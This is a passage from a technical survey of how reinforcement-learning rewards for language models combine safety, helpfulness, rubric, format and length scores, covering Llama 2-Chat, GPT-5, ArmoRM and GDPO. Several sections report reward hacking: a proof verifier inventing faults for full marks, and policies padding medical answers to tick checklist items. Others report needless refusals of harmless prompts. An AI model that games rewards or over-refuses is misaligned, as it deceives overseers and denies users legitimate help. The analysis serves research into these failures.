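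It can also give a lower reward to a response that is better on both scores. Suppose an untagged prompt has two poor responses. Response A has a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.01. Its safety score is below the threshold, so its reward is the safety score alone, 0.14. Response B has a safety score of 0.16, which is above the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.05. Response B is safer and more helpful but gets the lower reward, which cannot happen in a weighted sum with positive weights or in a product of positive scores.

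The anomaly occurs only when the safer response is unhelpful. A response below the safety threshold always receives a reward under 0.15, so any response above the threshold with a helpfulness score of at least 0.15 will receive a higher reward. The anomaly is worrying when the developers have failed to tag a dangerous prompt. A bare refusal might be very safe but score only 0.05 on helpfulness, in which case a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14 would receive a higher reward than the refusal.

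Many unsafe responses may also score above the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored higher. On an untagged prompt, responses like these would receive their helpfulness score with no deduction. A fixed threshold also relies on a given score meaning the same thing for every prompt, which training on comparisons alone does not guarantee. Meta's developers checked both models against people's ratings on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall.

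The developers' results do not show how well the rule worked. They trained several versions of Llama 2-Chat by fine-tuning on the model's highest-scoring samples and added PPO only near the end. They published no comparison between the threshold and a weighted sum of the same scores.

Later systems have fixed parts of this design. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training models that search the web, also chooses the reward based on which dataset a prompt comes from. But on its safety prompts, unsafe responses receive a negative score and safe ones earn more if they are more helpful, so a useful safe answer scores higher than an equally safe refusal. SafeSearch also gives small rewards for safe search queries and penalties for unsafe ones, because judging only the final answer did not teach the model to search safely.

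*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a threshold for agents that use software tools. The usual reward is the share of required criteria that the agent meets, minus a term for forbidden content. If the agent causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25. If c is the share of criteria met, an agent that completes the whole task but causes such a side effect earns 0, the same as an agent that achieves nothing and breaks nothing. An agent that tries to reach the system behind the test environment earns −0.25, whatever else it achieves. The reward still jumps at the threshold, but agents no longer earn more for serious violations than for harmless failures.

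### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a case where this approach failed. The request was for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. The model answered fully when the request was worded as an engineering problem, but refused outright when slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information.

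For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with "safe-completion" training, which judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. One reward model gives a safety score s from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. On a dangerous request, the policy can therefore raise its reward by writing a better refusal.

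To keep the product unchanged after a small loss of safety, helpfulness has to rise by h/s times that loss. Two responses with the same reward of 0.32 show how the rate moves:

| Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness needed to offset a safety loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | about 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | about 0.005 |

Offsetting a small loss of safety takes four times as much helpfulness in the helpful but risky response. The rate is constant only in percentages, since a 1% fall in safety always takes roughly a 1% rise in helpfulness to offset. Developers who want another rate can raise the scores to different powers. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks lists of items, does this with a weighted geometric mean, whose weights still set a trade-off rate between percentage changes in the scores. It does not guarantee an improvement on every objective or a point on the Pareto front.

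For positive scores, log(h · s) = log h + log s, so the product ranks single responses in the same order as a sum of logarithms and satisfies preferential independence. This is why the product and the log-sigmoid sum order the three responses in the opening table the same way. The two can rank gambles differently, because averaging a product is not the same as averaging its logarithm. For example, a policy that alternates equally between scoring 0.9 on both qualities and 0.1 on both has an average product of 0.41, while a policy that always scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has an average of 0.09. The product therefore violates additive independence, since it rewards a policy for making helpfulness and safety occur together.

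Zeros need separate treatment because a zero on either safety or helpfulness makes the whole reward zero. If a recipe for poison has a safety score of 0, a clear version and a muddled version both get a reward of 0, so the reward no longer favours the clear one. But a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0 also gets a reward of 0, so the formula gives a useless refusal the same reward as expert instructions for a bomb. OpenAI's broad definition of helpfulness should make this rare, because a well-explained refusal gets some credit, but it also makes the policy's safety depend on how the helpfulness model grades refusals. *OneTrans-GSR* uses a small positive floor to prevent a single low score from reducing the whole reward to zero.

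A reward of zero also does not rule a response out. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of a response with reward 1 against one with reward 0 by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only 2.7 at β = 1. For the borderline request, suppose β = 0.1 and the starting model gives the three responses equally often. Under the product, the policy gives the partial answer 63% of the time, the refusal 28% and the full answer 8%. Under the log-sigmoid sum with references of zero, it gives the partial answer 95% of the time and the full answer less than 0.01%, because the logarithm spreads low rewards much further apart. A developer using the product can get a similar effect with a weaker KL penalty, at the risk of more reward hacking.

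The product also changes which measurement errors matter. Doubling every safety score leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but adding a constant to every safety score can change it. The reverse is true of a weighted sum. If a more lenient grader added 0.1 to both safety scores in the table above, the helpful but risky response would score 0.40 and the cautious one 0.36. A product therefore needs a meaningful zero. OpenAI's safety scores have one, since 0 stands for a serious violation in its written policy, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

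### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two models built like OpenAI's o4-mini, one given refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides the type of safety training.

Three to five outside reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

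| Model | Responses rated safe | More helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh helpfulness and safety together. In the controlled pair, the share of responses they called clearly unsafe fell by a third.

Automated graders assessed four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts. Compared with refusal training, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left it much the same on benign and malicious ones. Illicit requests with malicious intent were a small exception, with slightly more unsafe responses, though these were probably less severe. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4.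 Part of that rise follows from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, and safe-completion training rewards offering such advice and alternatives.

The unsafe responses that the models did produce tended to be less dangerous. Yuan and colleagues also used 620 prompts about biology that could help someone cause serious harm, or only looked as if they could. In the controlled pair, safety was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher with safe completions. On these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because a graded safety score penalises a minor violation less than a severe one, it would encourage such a shift in a weighted sum too.

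The controlled comparison changed much more than the formula. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned the safe-completion model on examples of direct answers, safe partial answers, and refusals with alternatives, whereas refusal training offered only compliance or refusal. The new reward also used a broader measure of helpfulness and scored the response itself instead of whether the model had correctly refused. For this approach, OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that would not materially help someone cause harm. The experiment is evidence that the whole package works better than refusal training. To isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, OpenAI would have to train another model on a weighted sum of the same two scores and keep everything else the same.

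### Later disclosures

Laboratories seldom publish the formulas behind their main products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the GPT-5 series, with new protections for cybersecurity. This suggests that OpenAI has kept the safe-completions approach, but it does not establish that OpenAI still multiplies the same two scores.

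*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs. The team first trained a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its original reward multiplied a check on the format by the accuracy of the score, so the verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore also multiplied the reward by a second model's rating of whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. This shows the value of checking the faults, but adding the rating to the reward might also have helped. With addition, however, a verifier could still have earned points for a correct score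 with invented faults.

The model that writes the proofs has a reward that mixes both operations:

R = format × (0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment)

The model must grade its own proof, and the accuracy is 1 minus the difference between its grade and the verifier's. The table gives the reward for a correctly formatted response, assuming the written self-assessment is otherwise sound.

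| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the model scores 0.24 if it admits the failure and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. Adding the scores for proof quality and honesty gives the model a reason to be honest even when it cannot solve the problem. Multiplying the two scores would give zero in both cases and remove that incentive. The formula does use multiplication, inside and outside the sum, for requirements that other strengths should not replace, such as a readable format and reported faults that actually exist.

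The same distinction matters for agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a weighted sum that rewarded an agent for grounding its answers and penalised wasted steps, whether or not the answers were correct. Those points are often easier to earn than correctness, so by its account such a sum can reward an agent without requiring it to be good.

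*FACES* (2026), a project on emotional-support conversations, provides the closest evidence to a test of the formulas themselves. It scored candidate responses on five qualities, combined the scores under four different rules, and selected the 457 responses with the highest rewards under each rule, about a quarter of the total. Under a linear sum, about 11 of the 457 selected responses (2.4%) had critical failures. None did under the other three rules, which were a geometric mean, the lowest of the five scores, and a rule that gates some scores on others. Responses that showed a good understanding of the situation but handled it badly received 103% of the average reward under the sum and 28% under the gated rule. These results come from selecting among existing responses, so no policy had a chance to learn to exploit the formulas.

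## Many attributes in one score: weights set once or chosen for each prompt

Llama 2-Chat and GPT-5 combine two scores. Other reward models rate each response on five, ten or nineteen attributes and combine the ratings in a weighted sum, so their developers have many more weights to choose. Few people could say how much coherence a point of correctness is worth, and developers have therefore tried to get the weights from data. Some search for the values that do best on a benchmark, some use a formula, and some train a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs the weights for it.

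### Searching on a benchmark

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models from NVIDIA that predict a response's ratings on five attributes. The training data cover 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on each attribute. Because the models learn from ratings instead of comparisons, their scores have no arbitrary constant for each prompt.

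The NVIDIA team merged the ratings by searching for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a better and a worse response, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher. The table gives the weights for two sizes of model. The last column multiplies the 70-billion-parameter model's weights by the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings, to show how much a typical difference in each rating changes the total.

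| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Standard deviation | 70B weight × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

The negative weight on verbosity lowers the scores of wordy responses. In the smaller model, one extra point of verbosity cancels half a point of correctness. The weight on helpfulness is less than half as large in the bigger model, although both models learned from the same ratings and the priorities had not changed. Annotators' ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so a search can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on which response scores higher.

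When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained language models on the 70B model's ratings, they kept its weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped the other two. The published penalty on verbosity was therefore used in the benchmark evaluation but not in training the language models.

In June 2024 the two reward models scored 88.8% and 92.0% on RewardBench's four main categories, and the larger one led the leaderboard. Tuning the weights on RewardBench itself inflated these scores, though probably not by much, because five weights are too few to fit 2,985 answers individually. Separate attributes were also not necessary for high accuracy. By October 2024 *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, an NVIDIA model that outputs a single score, had reached 94.1%.

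### Weights from a formula

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted weights that need neither a search on a benchmark nor extra training. They had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 human comparisons under each of ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping. The more widely a rule's ratings were spread, the less often they agreed with the human choices. Across the ten rules, the correlation between spread and agreement was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons and −0.96 on a second dataset.

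ENCORE turns this pattern into weights:

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ / 2) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ / 2)

Hₖ is the entropy of rule k's ratings. It is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Suppose that under one rule 90% of responses get one rating and 10% get another, while under a second rule the ratings are spread evenly over five levels. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.61 (with natural logarithms), so the second rule gets 53% as much weight as the first. The formula gives less weight to rules with higher entropy but still includes them in the sum.

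On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights on the same ten ratings. Most of the gain came from one set of requests that a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On harmless questions that look dangerous, accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 72.4%, so the reward model still often preferred a needless refusal. With a different starting model, random weights scored 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%, and ENCORE scored higher than both.

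Entropy is a risky measure of reliability. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, although it couldn't distinguish between responses. If good and bad responses were equally common, a perfect rule that gave every good one the top rating and every bad one the bottom rating would have an entropy of 0.69. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule that does not rate better responses higher, but a rule can have that fault at any entropy. The formula therefore depends on a pattern they found in ten rules. It also ignores how harmful a violation is, so its weights don't reflect priorities among the rules.

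### One weight on brevity, two prompts

Both methods use the same weights for every prompt, which can fail even when the ratings are accurate. In one example from NVIDIA's instructions to annotators, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The instructions rate the response "No" as more helpful than the same answer in a full sentence. For comparison, a parent might ask for a bedtime story and get either a long, rich one or a bare one of a few lines. The table applies the 340B model's weights. The ratings for the stories are invented.

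| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Total without verbosity | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.17 | 5.51 |
| Rich story | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6.47 | 5.15 |
| Bare story | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6.17 | 6.17 |

The verbosity penalty corrects the ranking for the yes-or-no question but reverses the correct ranking for the story. "No" scores higher only if the penalty is above 0.085 per point, and the rich story scores higher only if it is below 0.075, so no single penalty ranks both pairs correctly with the other weights held fixed. A lower weight on complexity would rank both correctly, but it would also change other rankings.

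NVIDIA's annotators judged verbosity against what the prompt called for, which should reduce the problem. They might have given the rich story a 2 instead of a 4, but it would still score lower, because its extra helpfulness adds 0.30 and two points of verbosity subtract 0.66.

### A network that reads the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, call fixed weights "too rigid". They want safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, and very little when a student needs help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, rates each response on 19 attributes. A small network takes the prompt, but not the response, as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one.

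Weights that cannot be negative cannot penalise length, and most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity. The developers therefore corrected each rating before weighting it:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ·v(x, y))

Here gᵢ(x) is the weight for prompt x, rᵢ is a rating and v is the verbosity rating. They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity across a large reference dataset. Multiplying out the brackets gives a total penalty of Σ gᵢ(x)·λᵢ per point of verbosity. This penalty also varies with the prompt, so a suitable network could make it smaller for the bedtime story than for the yes-or-no question.

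The correction removes the average link between ratings and length, whatever its cause. If longer answers in the reference dataset were often better because they covered more, it also removes the credit they deserved for that.

In June 2024 ArmoRM, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 90.8% on RewardBench's four main categories, between NVIDIA's two models. With some older test sets included, it scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the single-score model it started from. That gap reflects the added ratings, extra data and length correction as well as the prompt-dependent weights. Li, Chen and colleagues ran a closer test of the weights by training a network of the same kind to weight their ten safety ratings. It scored 86.0%, half a point more than equal weights. But all their test prompts concerned safety, so the ideal weights probably varied less than they would between a dangerous request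 and a mathematics problem.

### Checklists as rewards

A checklist written for each prompt makes the reward depend on the prompt without a weighting network. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. The model also gave each item a label with a fixed weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall to avoid (0.9). A judge model checked whether the response met each item, and the reward was the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items.

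One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The checklist has two essential items (the right formula and a dose of about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that meets every item except the dose scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81, without answering the question. A response that avoids the pitfall but gives only the formula and the dose scores 0.55.

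Gunjal and colleagues compared this sum with showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one score from 1 to 10. The overall score gave the strongest results, and they warn that fixed sums "can be brittle". A generic checklist for all prompts did worse than checklists written for each question. The importance labels mattered little. On 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the labels scored 37.2% and the one trained without them scored 38.8%.

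Two reports from late 2026 found a larger difference between the sum and the overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical checklists and used another model to judge its responses on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria about whether the response gets the main decision right.

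| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

When the model was trained on the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half, and changing the weights did not help. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Tests on the untrained model's answers suggest why: naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

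With all-or-nothing groups, the reward for meeting one item depends on how often the policy meets the others in its group. Suppose a group has three items of equal weight, and the policy meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Meeting the third then adds, on average, 0.12 times as much reward as it would in a plain sum. If the policy meets each of the first two 90% of the time, it adds 2.43 times as much. The policy therefore gains most by completing a group and little by meeting scattered items. A version with partial credit for each group did about as well, so the strict rule may matter less than not rewarding every item separately.

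Neither alternative restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. In science, regrouping the items or asking for one score recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting each group as a single requirement recovered 7.5.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares the same two rewards, a weighted sum and a judge's overall score, on the harder part of HealthBench. The weighted sum scored higher before adjusting for length, 56.2 to 50.5, but much lower afterward, 3.8 to 31.9, because its answers had grown about twice as long. NAVER's researchers suggest that the judge's overall score stops rising once further items no longer change the judge's assessment, whereas a sum gives credit for every item. They trained most configurations only once, but a gap of 28 points is unlikely to be noise. They chose the overall score for their own model.

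*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate items but replaces their assigned points with a statistical model of the kind used to score exams. The model estimates a single underlying quality from the pattern of passes and failures. In a standard model of this type, the estimate rises with a weighted count of the items passed, and items that separate good responses from bad ones more sharply get more weight. Like ENCORE's weights, these reflect how informative an item is, not how much it matters. The method scored 1.7 points above a standard baseline on a measure of criteria met, but that kind of score rose in the medical experiments while the answers got worse.

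### What prompt-dependent weights cost

With NVIDIA's fixed weights, anyone can recompute a total from five ratings and see that verbosity lowered the rich story's total by 1.32 points. ArmoRM also reports its ratings and weights, but there are 19 of each and the weights change with every prompt. A developer who has checked the weights for one prompt can't assume the next prompt will get the same ones. Nor can the developer list in advance the requests for which safety will get little weight, which might include a dangerous request worded as a chemistry exercise.

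The labels on the ratings may also be misleading. The online analysis *do reward models encode what their labels claim* points out that ArmoRM's developers validated only the final combined score. A high score on RewardBench does not show that the "honesty" rating measures honesty, since the network could use it as a proxy for something else that predicts people's choices.

The weighting network also has to learn from overall judgements. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained theirs with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons that record only which response was better. Their method therefore still depends on judgements of whole responses, even though it rates attributes separately, and any bias in those judgements can pass into the weights. NVIDIA's search relied on overall judgements too, but it had only five numbers to set. ArmoRM's network has about six million parameters, and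 each comparison is direct evidence only about the weights for its own prompt, so the network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A judge that gives one overall score for a checklist is even harder to inspect, because it has no explicit weights.

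## Correctness, format and length: when reward weights do not set priorities

Many models now learn mathematics, programming and tool use from scores that a short program can compute, for example by checking whether an answer is correct, follows the required format and stays within a length limit. Each score's influence on training depends on its weight, how much it varies, how easily the model can raise it and whether it rises and falls with the other scores. Giving correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5 therefore may not make correctness count for twice as much.

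### Comparing responses within a group

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, typically between 4 and 16. GRPO adds up each response's weighted rewards and converts the total into an advantage:

advantage = (total − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

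Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem, and correctness and format both have a weight of 1. One solution is correct and well formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and one is neither. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82. GRPO subtracts the average from each total and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

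*GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, shows that the division can hide information about the rewards. Its example is a group of two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
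| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their rewards, so a response that earns both rewards when the other earns neither gets the same credit as one that wins by a single reward.

GDPO, the proposed remedy, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. When two responses have total rewards of 0 and 2, the better one gets 0.71 for each of the two rewards, or 1.41 altogether. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the training batch so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

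Leaving out the division would also distinguish the cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 for a gap of one and ±1 for a gap of two. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this when training a small Qwen model to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, the model used the required format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO. This may be because correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups that differed only in format had little influence on training.

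*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to scores that can take any value, such as the accuracy and fluency of an image caption. In a group of three or more responses, the separate scores affect a response's GRPO advantage only through their total. This loses information, but a fixed weighted sum is supposed to treat two captions with the same total alike.

### Dividing by the spread changes the weights

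GRPO preserves the trade-off rate set by the weights within a group, because it subtracts the same number from every total and divides by another, but GDPO does not preserve this rate. Suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor well formatted. With equal weights, the first three have the same total, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives the correct response 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each, because correctness was rarer in this group. If two responses had been correct and one well formatted, GDPO would have favoured the well-formatted one.

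Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule. Treating the averages and standard deviations as constants, they show that GDPO trains on a weighted sum in which reward k has the weight

wₖ / σₖ(x)

where σₖ(x) is the standard deviation of that reward among the responses to prompt x. In a group of 16, a pass-or-fail reward that one response misses therefore gets about twice the weight of a reward that half of them miss. A reward that all 16 earn drops out. The developer's weights stay fixed, but the trade-off rate changes from prompt to prompt and shifts as the policy improves.

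The division can also magnify trivial differences. In an example from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), fluctuations of 0.05 in an almost perfect score become advantages of 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement in another score. GDPO then ranks the wrong response higher.

GDPO also does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three responses, two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second, and write that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages. The advantages are nonzero for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two sets are exact opposites, so each response's total advantage is zero, as it is under GRPO.

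GDPO can still train a better model, and in NVIDIA's tool-calling test it raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. Other teams' results are mixed. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on tool calling. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for all three models with three rewards, but for only one with two rewards. Olaleye and colleagues found that GDPO did better on new prompts with three rewards but not with two or four.

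### A lower length weight that changed little

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether weights can set priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 40,000 math competition problems. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.25.

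The table gives accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the share of over-long responses in brackets. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length counts only if correct | GDPO, length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
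| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its responses. With the ordinary length reward, cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the trained model exceeded the limit. Over-long responses were slightly rarer at 0.5 than at 0.75 under both algorithms. Their share clearly rose only at 0.25, where it stayed below 5%.

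*GDPO* argues that training maximises the length reward first, almost regardless of the weights, because shortening an answer is easier than solving a hard problem. The training curves fit this account. With equal weights, a smaller version of the model reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first.

The way the two rewards add up explains part of the result without reference to difficulty. Both rewards are 0 or 1, so exceeding the limit increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. At a weight of 0.5, the extra reasoning has to add more than 50 percentage points. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time within the limit and 50% of the time beyond it. Going over the limit adds 0.3 to the expected correctness reward but forfeits the full length weight, so the short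 answer has the higher expected total at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the long answer has the higher total only at 0.25.

On this reading, a weight of 0.5 expresses more than a mild preference for brevity, since staying within the limit adds half as much reward as a correct answer. This calculation is exact for the raw totals that GRPO uses within a group. GDPO rescales the two rewards, but its results follow much the same pattern.

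### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The second experiment changed the reward itself. With c for correctness and s for a response within the limit, each 0 or 1, the total became

c + w·c·s

With w = 1, a short correct answer gets a reward of 2, a long correct answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. A long answer now has the higher expected reward if it is more than (1 + w) times as likely to be correct as a short one. In the example, the long answer still has the higher expected reward even at w = 1, at 0.5 compared with 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the short one. On an easier problem that the model solves 80% of the time within the limit and 90% of the time beyond it, the short answer has the higher expected reward, at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 compared with 0.9.

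At a weight of 1, this change raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. GDPO's average accuracy across all five mathematics benchmarks rose less, from 68.8% to 70.4%. GRPO gained 3.1 points on AIME but nothing on average.

Liu, Dong and colleagues add that changing the length reward's weight had more predictable effects once that reward depended on correctness. For GDPO, most of the change on AIME came when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, which raised the share of over-long responses to 31.9%. Lowering the weight further had little effect on length, and no weight below 1 improved accuracy on AIME.

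The new formula violates preferential independence, because a short response ranks above a long one only when both are correct. It resembles the threshold in Llama 2-Chat, but it never gives a lower reward to a response that is better on both criteria. Its drawback is that it does not reward the model for keeping wrong answers short. Over-long responses became most common on AIME, where the model had also exceeded the limit most often before training, and stayed at 1.4% on the easiest of the five benchmarks.

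Developers can also make another score depend on length. In Ye and colleagues' captioning system, a reward for accuracy encourages short captions and a reward for coverage encourages long ones. A caption earns the reward for good language only if its length relative to a reference caption falls within a set range. Ye and colleagues preferred this to penalising every departure from the reference length, because such a penalty could make the model settle on that length too early in training.

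### When scores rise and fall together

Making one reward depend on another also makes the two correlated. Olaleye and colleagues trained a tool-calling model with format and length scores that dropped to zero whenever accuracy was zero, so the scores tended to move together. They ask what a weight means when rewards are correlated in this way.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5. Both scores have been normalised to a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance of each score with the weighted sum is its own weight plus 0.8 times the other weight:

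accuracy: 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4
format: 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3

The weights differ by a factor of two, but the total tracks format almost as closely as it tracks accuracy. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer meant by the weights, and Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three readings. The table shows the multipliers for the two normalised scores in this example under each reading.

| What the weights of 1 and 0.5 describe | Multiplier on accuracy | Multiplier on format |
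|---|---|---|
| The value of a point of each score | 1 | 0.5 |
| The importance of each score's decorrelated component | 1.12 | 0 |
| The covariance of each score with the total | 1.67 | −0.83 |

For simplicity, the table treats one point as one standard deviation. The same two weights can reward good format, ignore it or penalise it, depending on how they are interpreted.

If the weights give the value of a point from each reward model, they don't need to be adjusted for correlation between the scores. As in the two-gamble test, the average total does not depend on which scores occur together.

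Olaleye and colleagues chose the decorrelated reading, on the grounds that a small weight on length should not grow just because length moves with accuracy. Their method, WAS-PO, estimates the correlations during training and removes them before adding. With two normalised scores A₁ and A₂ and weights a and b, the ordinary sum is

a·A₁ + b·A₂ = ½(a + b)·(A₁ + A₂) + ½(a − b)·(A₁ − A₂)

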